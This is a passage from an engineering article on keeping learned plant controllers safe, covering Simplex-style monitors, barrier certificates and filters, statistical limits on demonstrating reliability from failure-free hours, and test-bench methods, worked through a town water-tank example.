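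This method shrinks the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one period. Phan and colleagues also describe monitors that simulate the plant for one period with the actual command, or compute every state it could reach. These monitors can switch to the backup later. Suppose the pump is at half flow and the learned controller proposes to keep it there. The level can rise by 2.5 cm during the period and 1.25 cm while the pump stops, and the sensor error adds 2 cm. The monitor can therefore accept this command at any reading up to 3.94 m. This limit is 6 cm higher than under the first method, but the plant needs a flow meter on the pump, and the proof depends on that meter being right.

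### Computing the future during operation

Few plants have a recoverable region that can be written in one line of algebra. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that instead simulate the backup during operation. The simulation starts from the state the proposed command would lead to. From there, the backup must keep the plant within its limits for a fixed number of steps and end in a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe. A larger set needs more analysis beforehand but allows a shorter simulation. Long simulations take more computing time, and their predictions become less accurate.

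When disturbances are unknown, the monitor needs a bound on all the states the plant could reach, not just a single simulated path. For the tank, two simulations provide this bound, one with zero demand and one with maximum demand, because higher demand always means a lower level under the same pump commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain a generalisation called mixed monotonicity, which produces a box around all reachable states from one simulation with twice as many variables. The box may be larger than necessary, which makes the monitor switch too early and reduces performance but not safety.

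A computer also simulates the plant only at sampled moments, so it could miss a brief departure from the limits between two samples. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampling good enough for most practical purposes but not strictly a proof. If the tank is sampled every second, tightening its limits by 5 mm would cover the gaps, because the level cannot move farther than that in a second.

A **barrier certificate** avoids these simulations. It is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall through zero while the backup is in control. For the tank's upper limit,

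h = 4.00 − L − 20q²

works. While the pump is slowing down, the level changes at (q − d)/10, where d is the demand, and the flow changes at −0.0025. Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = −(q − d)/10 + 0.1q = d/10

Demand is never negative, so h never falls and the system stays within the upper limit. For the lower limit, h = L − 1.00 − 20(0.05 − q)². While the pump speeds up, this h grows at a rate of (0.05 − d)/10, which is also never negative.

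Damare and colleagues derive the switching condition from h automatically. Their decision module predicts the value of h one period ahead with a Taylor series, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches if the result is zero or less. The error bound holds only while the plant stays within its operating bounds, so the module also switches when the state is closer to those bounds than it could move in one period.

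These checks need little computing power, but finding h can be hard. Damare and colleagues use two methods. One works only for systems with polynomial equations, and the other trains a neural network as a candidate certificate, then verifies it with an optimisation program. They applied the polynomial method to a microgrid, a small power network with its own energy sources. The certificate covered only one requirement, keeping a voltage within 3% of its target, and had 41 terms for one source, 67 for two and 92 for three. In simulation, the resulting condition triggered about three control periods before a violation would have occurred, so it was not very cautious.

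### Doing without a verified backup

Some good backup controllers, such as model predictive controllers, are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup's safety with a check on each plan the backup makes.

The decision module always stores a sequence of commands that has passed a safety check. In each period, the learned controller proposes a command, and the unverified backup extends it into a longer sequence intended to bring the system to safety. The module simulates this sequence under every allowed disturbance, with the last command repeated forever. If the system stays safe, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If it does not, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the stored sequence. The plant therefore receives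 only commands that passed the check, and safety again follows by induction. The proof requires a correct decision module and a safe initial sequence, but does not depend on either controller.

A module that rejected every new sequence would be just as safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a second theorem giving the conditions under which the learned controller keeps full control: all its commands must be recoverable, the backup must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe sequence. These conditions are demanding, and an operator can only learn by measurement how closely a real design meets them.

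The basic version suits the water tank poorly because no fixed sequence of pump commands is safe forever when future demand is unknown. The tank empties if the pump stays off, and overflows at any other constant setting once the town stops drawing water. The sequence would have to end by handing over to a feedback controller such as the PID loop, which engineers would have to verify at least for levels near its set point. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which the backup steers the system into a region where a stable controller can hold it. This reduces the verification needed but doesn't eliminate it.

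### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in the traditional Simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over. A waterworks could therefore lose the benefit of the learned controller after one bad command. Their Neural Simplex returns control to the learned controller either when a simulation predicts that the learned controller will not trigger another switch for a set number of periods, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The choice between these rules does not affect safety, since the switching condition still applies after the return.

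Neural Simplex also tries to correct the network. While the backup runs the plant, the network keeps issuing commands in shadow mode. A training program simulates the effect of each command and heavily penalizes the unrecoverable ones. In tests on a simulated pendulum, networks trained with this penalty produced no unrecoverable commands, while networks trained on the backup's substituted commands produced at least one in every run, probably because substitution keeps the consequences of bad commands out of the network's training.

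An operator who doesn't want a controller to change in service could keep the hand-back rule and leave out the retraining.

### Filters that alter a command

A switch replaces the whole command, even if a small correction would have been enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative, active set invariance filtering. The filter chooses the command u that is closest to the learned controller's command while keeping a barrier function from shrinking too quickly. It minimises

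(u − u_learned)²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. When h is large, the plant is far from danger and the constraint rarely matters. When h reaches zero, the constraint prevents it from falling any further.

For the tank, u is the rate at which the pump's flow changes and α is 0.05 per second, so h may lose at most 5% of its value each second. With the pump at full speed and no demand, the filter does nothing below 3.85 m. It slows the pump at half the maximum rate at 3.90 m and at the full rate at 3.95 m. Allowing for the sensor error and the 10-second period would lower these levels by several centimetres.

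The filter's smooth response reduces wear on the equipment, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every period and may start to intervene earlier than a switch would. Engineers also have to prove that there is always an allowed command that satisfies the constraint. In the tank there is, because stopping the pump as fast as possible never makes h smaller. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

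A learned controller that only adjusts the PID loop's set point needs a slightly different safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues mention reference governors, which alter the set point before it reaches the ordinary controller. For the tank, the governor might refuse any set point that could make the loop overshoot a limit.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof depends on the accuracy of the **plant model**. If wear doubles the pump's stopping time to 40 seconds, the level can rise by 10 cm after a stop command. A monitor that still switches at 3.88 m would let it reach 4.05 m. Operators can guard against this error by timing the pump regularly, but some numbers in a larger model may be harder to check. Damare and colleagues compared their equations with a detailed power-system simulator and found average voltage differences of 0.12% or less. This supports their algebra, but it is weaker evidence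 that the equations match a real network, because the simulator is also a model.

The designers also have to set a bound on disturbances. Suppose a water main bursts and the outflow rises to 0.10 cubic metres a second, twice the pump's capacity. No controller can hold the level then, and the proof no longer applies, but the learned controller could still make the outcome worse. If the PID loop had been holding the tank at 2.50 m, the level would take about five minutes to reach the lower limit with the pump at full speed. If the learned controller had let the level drop to 1.12 m to save electricity, there would be almost no time, even though both levels are safe according to the proof.

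The monitor needs accurate sensor readings. If the level sensor freezes at 2.50 m, the monitor will not switch to the backup, and at full inflow the tank can reach its upper limit in five minutes. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing signals and implausible values. A frozen reading can pass both checks, so the tank also needs a second sensor or a check that the measured level changes as expected from the pump's flow. Damare and colleagues report that their design withstood adversarial attacks on the network, which are small changes to its input that cause bad commands. The decision module could still catch those commands because the attacks did not alter its own input. This result does not cover an attacker who could alter both inputs.

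A backup must also be able to act in time. Each additional second between a reading and the pump's response can bring the tank's level another 5 mm closer to its limit. In the microgrid experiment, a round trip to the computer running the network took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period of 3.2 milliseconds, so the network's commands arrived one period late. The decision module has to check such a command against the present state of the plant, and the backup needs a faster connection. Mehmood and colleagues recommend separate hardware for the unverified controllers, so that a crash there cannot also stop the decision module. Interlocks can also prevent the backup from acting. The tank's backup may order full speed at 1.12 m, but the interlock keeps the pump from starting if the valve on its suction side is shut, so a proof that leaves out the interlock is wrong about what the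 backup can do.

Finally, the plant must have a **safe state or a safe way to keep going**. A rover can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its backup might circle, which is safe only until the fuel runs low. The tank has no safe resting state either, so its backup must control the level indefinitely. If the process is too complex for a simple controller, there may be no backup to verify.

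The proof covers the logic but not the hardware it runs on. A relay can stick, and the computer running the monitor can fail, so the float switch near the rim is still necessary. Under the IEC standard, no one can claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system. That limit presumably also applies to a monitor that doesn't meet the standard, however rigorous the proof.

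### The price of caution

A monitor that assumes the worst case keeps the learned controller out of part of the operating envelope. In the tank, the controller can still use 2.76 m of the 3.00 m range, but this depends on fast checks and good equipment.

| Monitor and equipment | Switches at (high) | Switches at (low) | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3.88 m | 1.12 m | 2.76 m |
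| Sensor error of 10 cm | 3.80 m | 1.20 m | 2.60 m |
| Pump takes 60 seconds to stop or start | 3.78 m | 1.22 m | 2.56 m |
| One check a minute | 3.63 m | 1.37 m | 2.26 m |
| One check every five minutes | 2.43 m | 2.57 m | None |

If the monitor checks the level only once every five minutes, the switching levels cross and the learned controller can never act. But the monitor can check every 10 seconds even if the learned controller sends new commands only every five minutes, which restores the full 2.76 m.

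The lost range matters most if the savings come from using it. A learned controller that fills the tank while electricity is cheap would use the top of the range every night if allowed. If the monitor stops it there each time, the operator pays for a learned controller but often gets the baseline's behavior. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues count activations and measure how much the monitor changes the commands.

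Repeated switching can be worse than either controller alone. Suppose the town draws a steady 0.03 cubic metres a second, the learned controller always commands full speed, and the monitor returns control to it as soon as the reading drops below 3.88 m. The backup stops the pump, the level falls slightly, the learned controller restarts the pump, and the level rises back to the switching point. Each cycle takes 50 seconds, so the pump stops and restarts more than 1,700 times a day. The level stays within its limits, but the pump probably won't last long. If the monitor waits until the level falls to 3.38 m to return control, each cycle takes nearly eight minutes.

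In more complicated systems, switching can amplify the oscillation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, explain that switching between stable controllers can make a system unstable. A stable controller may let a disturbance grow briefly before it decays, and if the system switches at the wrong times, the growth repeats and the decay never happens. Jäger and colleagues therefore require a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup before the learned controller may return. This rule never delays a switch to the backup, so it doesn't weaken the safety proof.

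Runtime assurance adds hardware and software that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller is enough, as the PID loop is for a single tank.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The controller it supervises is the human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before the system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

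One rescue is good evidence that the design can work outside a simulator. But it is weak evidence of how often the system fails to act or acts unnecessarily, and no evidence about learned controllers, which may make different mistakes than pilots do.

We can learn more from this case about the drawbacks of caution. The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Interference matters because a pilot can turn the system off, and one pilot in a study expected that a single false activation would lead others to do so. To find out what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The tank's simple monitor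 would do badly by this measure, because at full pump speed and a demand of 0.03 it switches at 3.88 m, almost a minute before it has to.

Certification standards have begun to cover runtime assurance. In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published one for unmanned aircraft, based on Simplex. A second version, published in 2021, also allows filters.

The F-16's collision avoidance system does not activate if a supporting subsystem fails, which leaves the pilot in control. This is reasonable with a trained pilot, but in a plant controlled by an unverified network, a fault in the monitor should hand control to the backup, which needs a working sensor of its own.

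## How much failure-free operation counts as proof

Engineers can prove that a Simplex design keeps a plant within its limits, but they can't use the proof to estimate how often the learned controller will make a dangerous error. Some plants also have no backup controller simple enough to verify. Operators then tend to rely on the learned controller's record of hours run without failure. An upper bound on the failure rate can be calculated from this record, but after a trial of a few weeks the bound is too high to be very useful.

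### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the luckier the operator must have been to see no failures. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which a perfect record would have had a probability below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

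e^(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, so after n hours without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It also applies to equipment that acts only when needed. After n independent demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is about 3/n.

A 35-day trial lasts 840 hours, so completing it with no failures rules out only rates above about one failure in 280 hours, or one every 12 days. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial does not show that. A controller that averages one failure per 1,000 hours, or almost nine a year, still has a 43% chance of completing the trial without a failure.

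| Failure rate to exclude | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one plant |
|---|---|---|
| Above one in 280 hours | 840 | 35 days |
| Above one a year | 26,300 | 3 years |
| Above one in 100,000 hours (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Above one in 1 million hours (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years |

A single failure in n hours of operation raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so excluding rates above one in 100,000 hours would take 54 years instead of 34.

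Counting commands instead of hours does not make the evidence stronger. The water tank's controller issues 302,400 commands in 35 days, so after a perfect trial its supplier could claim an error rate below one in 100,000 commands. At 360 commands an hour, that is the same limit as one failure in 280 hours.

### Which hours count

The rule holds only if the plant keeps meeting the conditions of the trial, in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. A trial of the tank in July is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the controller will be in January.

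Rare events are a harder problem, because even a very long trial contains few of them. Suppose a large fire once every five years sends the town's demand from almost nothing to its maximum within a minute. A 35-day trial has a 2% chance of including such a fire, and a 34-year trial would include about seven. If the controller handled all seven correctly, its overall failure rate would be low, mainly because fires are rare, but the 95% upper bound on the probability that it mishandles the next fire would still be 35%.

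Failure-free hours also count only for the version of the controller that ran them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a programmer who corrects a fault may introduce a worse one, and they see no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the new program for a long time without failure. This applies even more to a learned controller, because retraining can change every weight in the network at once. The count therefore restarts at zero after each retraining. If an operator retrains every 30 days, no version accumulates more than 720 hours, and the bound on the failure rate never falls below one failure in 240 hours. A controller that learns continuously has almost no record for its current version. Engineers could keep some of the old record by proving that the new network's commands never differ much from the old one's, but that requires analysing the network, which Simplex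 was meant to avoid.

### The limits of testing

Testing quickly becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement would fail once every ten billion hours on average, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

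Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

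Their own main argument concerns what a reasonable person should believe after a perfect test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without failure should give the program a probability of

t / (t + s)

of running for a further s hours without failure. There is thus a 50:50 chance that it will last another t hours. After a perfect 35-day trial, this person should give the tank's controller only a 9% chance of getting through the next year. To justify a 95% chance, the trial would have to last 19 years.

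Both papers are mainly about failure rates far below what a waterworks needs from its ordinary controllers. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one in 10 million hours and "moderate reliability" for those between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million. IEC doesn't let designers assume a rate better than one in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, which is in the middle of the moderate range. The operator of such a system therefore needs to gather 34 years' worth of evidence in less than 34 years, which is difficult but not unrealistic. Sufficient evidence is much harder to gather for safety systems at the higher SILs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate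 this way.

### Prior evidence, many plants and faster tests

Operators usually know something about a controller before the trial, from simulation or similar plants. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the trial results. However, it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, and an assessor who invents parts of the distribution may distort the answer.

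Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only the parts of the prior distribution they can justify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. The calculation then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the worst prediction after the trial.

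For the tank, suppose engineers are 90% confident before the trial that the learned controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours. They have no view on how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. After n failure-free hours, the lowest probability of surviving the next m hours is the minimum, over all higher rates λ, of

[0.9 e^(−(n+m)/100,000) + 0.1 e^(−λ(n+m))] / [0.9 e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1 e^(−λn)]

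The numerator is the probability of surviving both the trial and the period after it, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the trial. When m is one year, the result is 82% before any trial, 85% after a perfect 35 days and 89% after a perfect year. In the worst case for the 35-day trial, the remaining 10% of the prior probability is on a failure rate of about one in 3,400 hours. A controller with that rate would probably pass the trial and then fail within the year.

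The person with no prior opinion arrived at 9% after the same trial. Almost all of the 85% therefore comes from the prior belief, which the engineers have to justify. A supplier's track record is one possible justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we start with no opinion of a supplier and all n of its earlier products met the target, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give the 90% in the example. But by the rule of three, it would take 34 years to show that each of the eight had met the target, and nobody has a good measure of how similar the ninth controller is to the others.

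Testing can even reduce confidence if the tests resemble each other. Calm summer nights at the waterworks are nearly identical, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that unless an assessor has a certain level of confidence before testing starts, favourable results will eventually lower it. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because a long run without failures may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

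**Many identical plants** can accumulate the required hours faster than one. If 34 towns run the same frozen network on similar tanks, they accumulate 300,000 hours in a year. For a controller sold in large numbers, this is the most practical way to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours. However, a year of data from 34 tanks in one region covers only one winter, and any fault in the network is present in all 34. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met their target of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The operator also has to show that a 35th tank is similar enough to the other 34 for the results to apply, since a tank with a slower pump may not be.

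Accelerated testing works best for slow processes. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day, testing could demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission in 1.3 years. At ten inputs a second, it would take 1.1 million years. They consider the 1.3-year figure optimistic because slow systems usually need more computing time for each input and someone also has to check the answers.

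Acceleration helps more when testers concentrate on the rare conditions. If the tank's controller handles 300 simulated fires without an error, the upper bound on the probability of mishandling one falls to 1%. Since a fire happens once in five years, the upper bound on the rate of failures from fires is one in 500 years. If each simulated fire lasts 20 minutes, the tests take 100 hours even at normal speed. However, the 300 fires must vary as real ones do, because a frozen network always gives the same response to the same sequence of inputs. The result also applies to the real tank only as far as the simulator matches it.

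### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

An operator can also reduce the reliability the learned controller needs. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary one, which is hard-wired and much simpler, prompted the work in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012).

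If both channels were complex, it would be wrong to multiply their failure probabilities, because a difficult demand can cause both to fail. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have had their failures been independent.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask a different question about the simple channel: how likely is it to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail? Let A be the complex channel, with a probability pA of failing on a demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. As a pessimistic assumption, suppose an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Imperfection is a fixed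 property of B, so once we know pA, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. We can therefore multiply:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

In practice, assessors are unsure of both pA and pB, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could affect both. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes, which gives a bound of C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With their example values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C.

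They also derive a version for continuous control under a monitor, in which the rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × P

Here F is the failure rate of the main controller, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the failure rate of any parts they share. In a plant with runtime assurance, the learned controller is the main controller. P must then include the probability that the backup is imperfect, because a correct alarm is useless if the backup cannot hold the level.

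Suppose the tank's engineers put P at one in 1,000. The 35-day trial supports an F of at most one in 280 hours. If the two channels fail independently, the combined rate is at most one in 280,000 hours, or one in 32 years. To support the same figure without a monitor, the learned controller would need 96 years of failure-free operation instead of 35 days.

This result is only as reliable as the estimate of P, which is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A Simplex proof is good evidence that P is small, but not that it is zero, because a proof can contain errors and applies to a formal description of the plant. Assessors also have to combine their uncertainty about both channels. Littlewood and Rushby quote the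 rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts", so someone who is 95% sure of F and 90% sure of P can be 85% sure of their product.

An average of one overflow in 32 years also combines the case where the monitor and backup are perfect, so the learned controller's errors never cause an overflow, with the case where they are imperfect and the tank may overflow every 12 days. A design fault in this channel can cause an overflow only in the second case, so the probability that one ever does is at most one in 1,000, however long the tank runs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection*, likewise see the chance that a system will never fail in its lifetime as one reason to assess perfection rather than a failure rate.

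The bound helps much less in four situations. The most common is probably when the monitor and the learned controller have a **shared part**. If both use the same level sensor, and it freezes once every ten years and causes an overflow each time, the combined rate rises from one overflow in 32 years to one in less than eight years. Improving the learned controller cannot reduce that rate below one overflow in ten years.

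A monitor can also check the wrong thing. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its readings only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor of how the fuel was distributed would have raised the alarm much earlier.

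Unnecessary takeovers can also be dangerous. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. For the tank, an unnecessary switch to the PID loop only wastes some electricity, so its monitor can be set cautiously.

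Finally, the **backup may be too complex** for anyone to believe it is perfect. If the backup is a second neural network or a large model predictive controller, both channels are complex and the simple product no longer applies. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the model to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but this still requires much stronger evidence than a short trial can provide.

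### Comparing performance with the baseline

The two-channel bound covers safety, but the operator must still find out whether the learned controller performs as well as the PID loop in normal operation. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a short, noisy trial could give that result even if the learned controller were much worse.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on how much worse the new drug could be. If the bound is below the margin, they call the new drug non-inferior.

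For the tank, the operator could compare electricity use per cubic metre with a margin of 1%. The learned controller runs on one day and the PID loop on the next, which makes one pair. Comparing neighbouring days removes most of the effect of the seasons. Suppose that over 30 pairs the learned controller uses 2% less electricity on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5%. The standard error of the mean is 5/√30, or 0.91%. For 30 pairs, the one-sided 95% bound lies 1.70 standard errors above the mean:

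−2% + 1.70 × 0.91% = −0.45%

The learned controller therefore uses at least 0.45% less electricity than the baseline, with 95% confidence. It easily meets the margin of 1% worse, and the trial has also shown that it is better. Shorter trials with the same mean and standard deviation would have been less convincing:

| Pairs of days | Upper bound on extra electricity | Within the 1% margin? | Shown to be better? |
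|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.8% | No | No |
| 10 | +0.9% | Yes | No |
| 30 | −0.45% | Yes | Yes |

The trial is short if the learned controller saves 2% of the electricity. If the two controllers actually used the same amount, the operator would need about 155 pairs, or ten months, for an 80% chance of meeting the 1% margin. A 2% margin would need only 39 pairs. This tempts operators to choose a generous margin, or to choose it after seeing the data, which makes the test worthless. It is better to set the margin in advance by working out how much extra electricity the other benefits, such as less manual tuning, are worth. Operators should also keep comparing new versions with the original baseline. If each of ten retrained controllers is 1% worse than the one before it, each could pass against its predecessor, but the last would use over 10% more electricity than the PID loop.

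Alternating days can still bias the comparison. If a factory draws a lot of water every second day, one controller always gets the high-demand days, so it is safer to toss a coin for the order within each pair. One controller can also leave pumping for the other. Suppose the town uses 1,728 cubic metres a day and the learned controller ends its day with the tank a metre lower than it started. The PID loop then has to pump the missing 10 cubic metres, about 0.6% of a day's total, the next day. This lowers one controller's total and raises the other's, so comparing electricity per day would show a false saving of 1.2%. Measuring electricity per cubic metre pumped removes most of this error.

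### At least as good overall

French railway engineers apply a similar principle to safety. GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. It is attractive for learned controllers because people already accept the risk of the baseline.

Littlewood and Strigini call the requirement that a new computer must not increase risk "often ambiguous". They give the example of a new alarm system, whose effect on safety depends on how often it misses a danger, how often it raises a false alarm and how well the operators are trained. They think the comparison is fairly easy only if the new system mimics the old one almost perfectly, but few operators would pay for a learned controller that did that. A learned controller for a town's water tank might halve the risk that the tank runs dry and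 double the risk that it overflows. To decide whether this is at least as good overall, someone has to judge how bad a flooded street is compared with a town without water.

The baseline's accident rate is also uncertain. If the PID loop has run for 20 years without an overflow, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one overflow in seven years. An operator would need a similar record to establish the same limit for the learned controller, and even then the two true rates could be very different.

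The energy trial is no substitute, because its result is an average over ordinary days and doesn't account for accidents that happen on none of those days. The learned controller was in charge for 30 days, or 720 hours, so even a perfect safety record would exclude only rates above one failure in ten days. If the controller caused an average of one overflow a year that the PID loop would have prevented, there would be a 92% chance of seeing none during the trial. Yet a 2% energy saving is worth about a week's electricity a year, so the operator would be better off with the PID loop if cleaning up that overflow cost more.

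## Experiments in simulators and on test benches

Results from simulated tests, such as the 300 fires in the earlier example, apply to the real plant only as far as the model matches it. A test bench partly removes this limitation by connecting real control equipment to the simulated plant.

### Replay, simulation and hardware in the loop

Engineers usually start with replay, in which they feed the controller measurements from the plant's archive and examine the commands it computes. Replay takes little effort, and the data contain real noise and gaps. But the PID loop's commands produced the recorded levels, so the learned controller's commands don't affect the measurements it receives next. Suppose a network for the water tank has learned to match the measured demand but always commands 0.002 cubic metres a second too much inflow. Its commands look almost the same as the PID loop's in replay,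 but in closed loop the level would rise by 0.2 mm a second and go from 2.50 m to the upper limit in about two hours.

A plant simulation reveals this error because the model computes each new level from the controller's last command. The simulation can also include events missing from the archive. In most simulations, though, the simulated clock stops while the controller calculates, so a slow controller performs as well as a fast one.

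In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the controller runs on its own equipment and exchanges signals with a simulator that runs in real time. ITEA's *Real Digital Twin divided in different layers*, from a European software programme, describes one such industrial test bed. One layer models every connection between the terminals and devices such as valves and sensors, and two others simulate the devices and the process. Engineers can therefore change the wiring model without changing the other layers.

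| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Measurements | Wrong units, crashes, impossible commands | Errors that build up through feedback |
| Plant simulation | Controller software | Drift, oscillation, poor response to rare events | Late messages, wiring errors, errors in the plant model |
| Hardware in the loop | Controller software, hardware and connections | Delays, overload, swapped terminals | Errors in the plant model, unmodelled wear |

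The microgrid experiment by Damare and colleagues came close to the last stage. Their real-time power simulator could not hold a network of the size they needed, so they ran the network on a separate PC. Most of the late commands described earlier came from the connection to this PC, because it was off campus. An ordinary simulation would not have shown this delay, but the measured delay applies only to that PC and connection, so a plant would need its own test.

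### A stunt-driving controller outside its training conditions

Test results can depend heavily on the choice of test conditions. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180° and drives on forwards. G-Maneuver sets a schedule of steering, pedal and gear commands and the conditions for moving from one phase to the next. Its developers had reported a success rate of 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

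Chandra Shekar and colleagues derived their test conditions from four physical failures: the car turns too little or too far, the tyres exceed their grip, the spin grows out of control, or the body rolls too much. For each failure, they asked which control decision would cause it and what would make that decision more likely. To test tyre grip, for example, they varied the weather. They also varied the wait before the manoeuvre, the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the heading at which it starts to counter-steer. As a check on the test itself, they included two settings that should make no difference: day or night, and how long the simulation ran on afterwards. All combinations made 1,152 trials.

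To pass, the car had to turn to within 10° of 180° while the controller was active. It also had to settle, with little rotation or sideways sliding in the last half second, which the training objective had not required. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and also settled in 195 (16.9%). The new test conditions therefore account for nearly all of the drop from 90.11%.

In more than half of all trials, the car turned too little. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the suspension was still settling. Reverse speed mattered almost as much. When steering began at 10 m/s, between 37.5% and 56.2% of trials passed, depending on the heading setting, but at 14 or 18 m/s almost none did. Only 4.9% passed in fog, compared with 22.6% in rain, even though the road was more slippery in rain. The car was already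 rolling at the start of the fog trials, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fog from that of the rolling start. Day and night gave nearly identical results, as expected.

The 16.9% is not an estimate of how often the controller would succeed on the road. Two of the varied quantities are the controller's own switching thresholds, and six of their twelve combinations never passed, so no operator would install them. The half-second start is also partly a product of the simulator, since a real car does not suddenly appear on the road just before a manoeuvre. With the best thresholds and without those starts, 54 of 72 trials (75%) passed. That is still well below the reported rate, although the 72 trials include the ambiguous fog ones.

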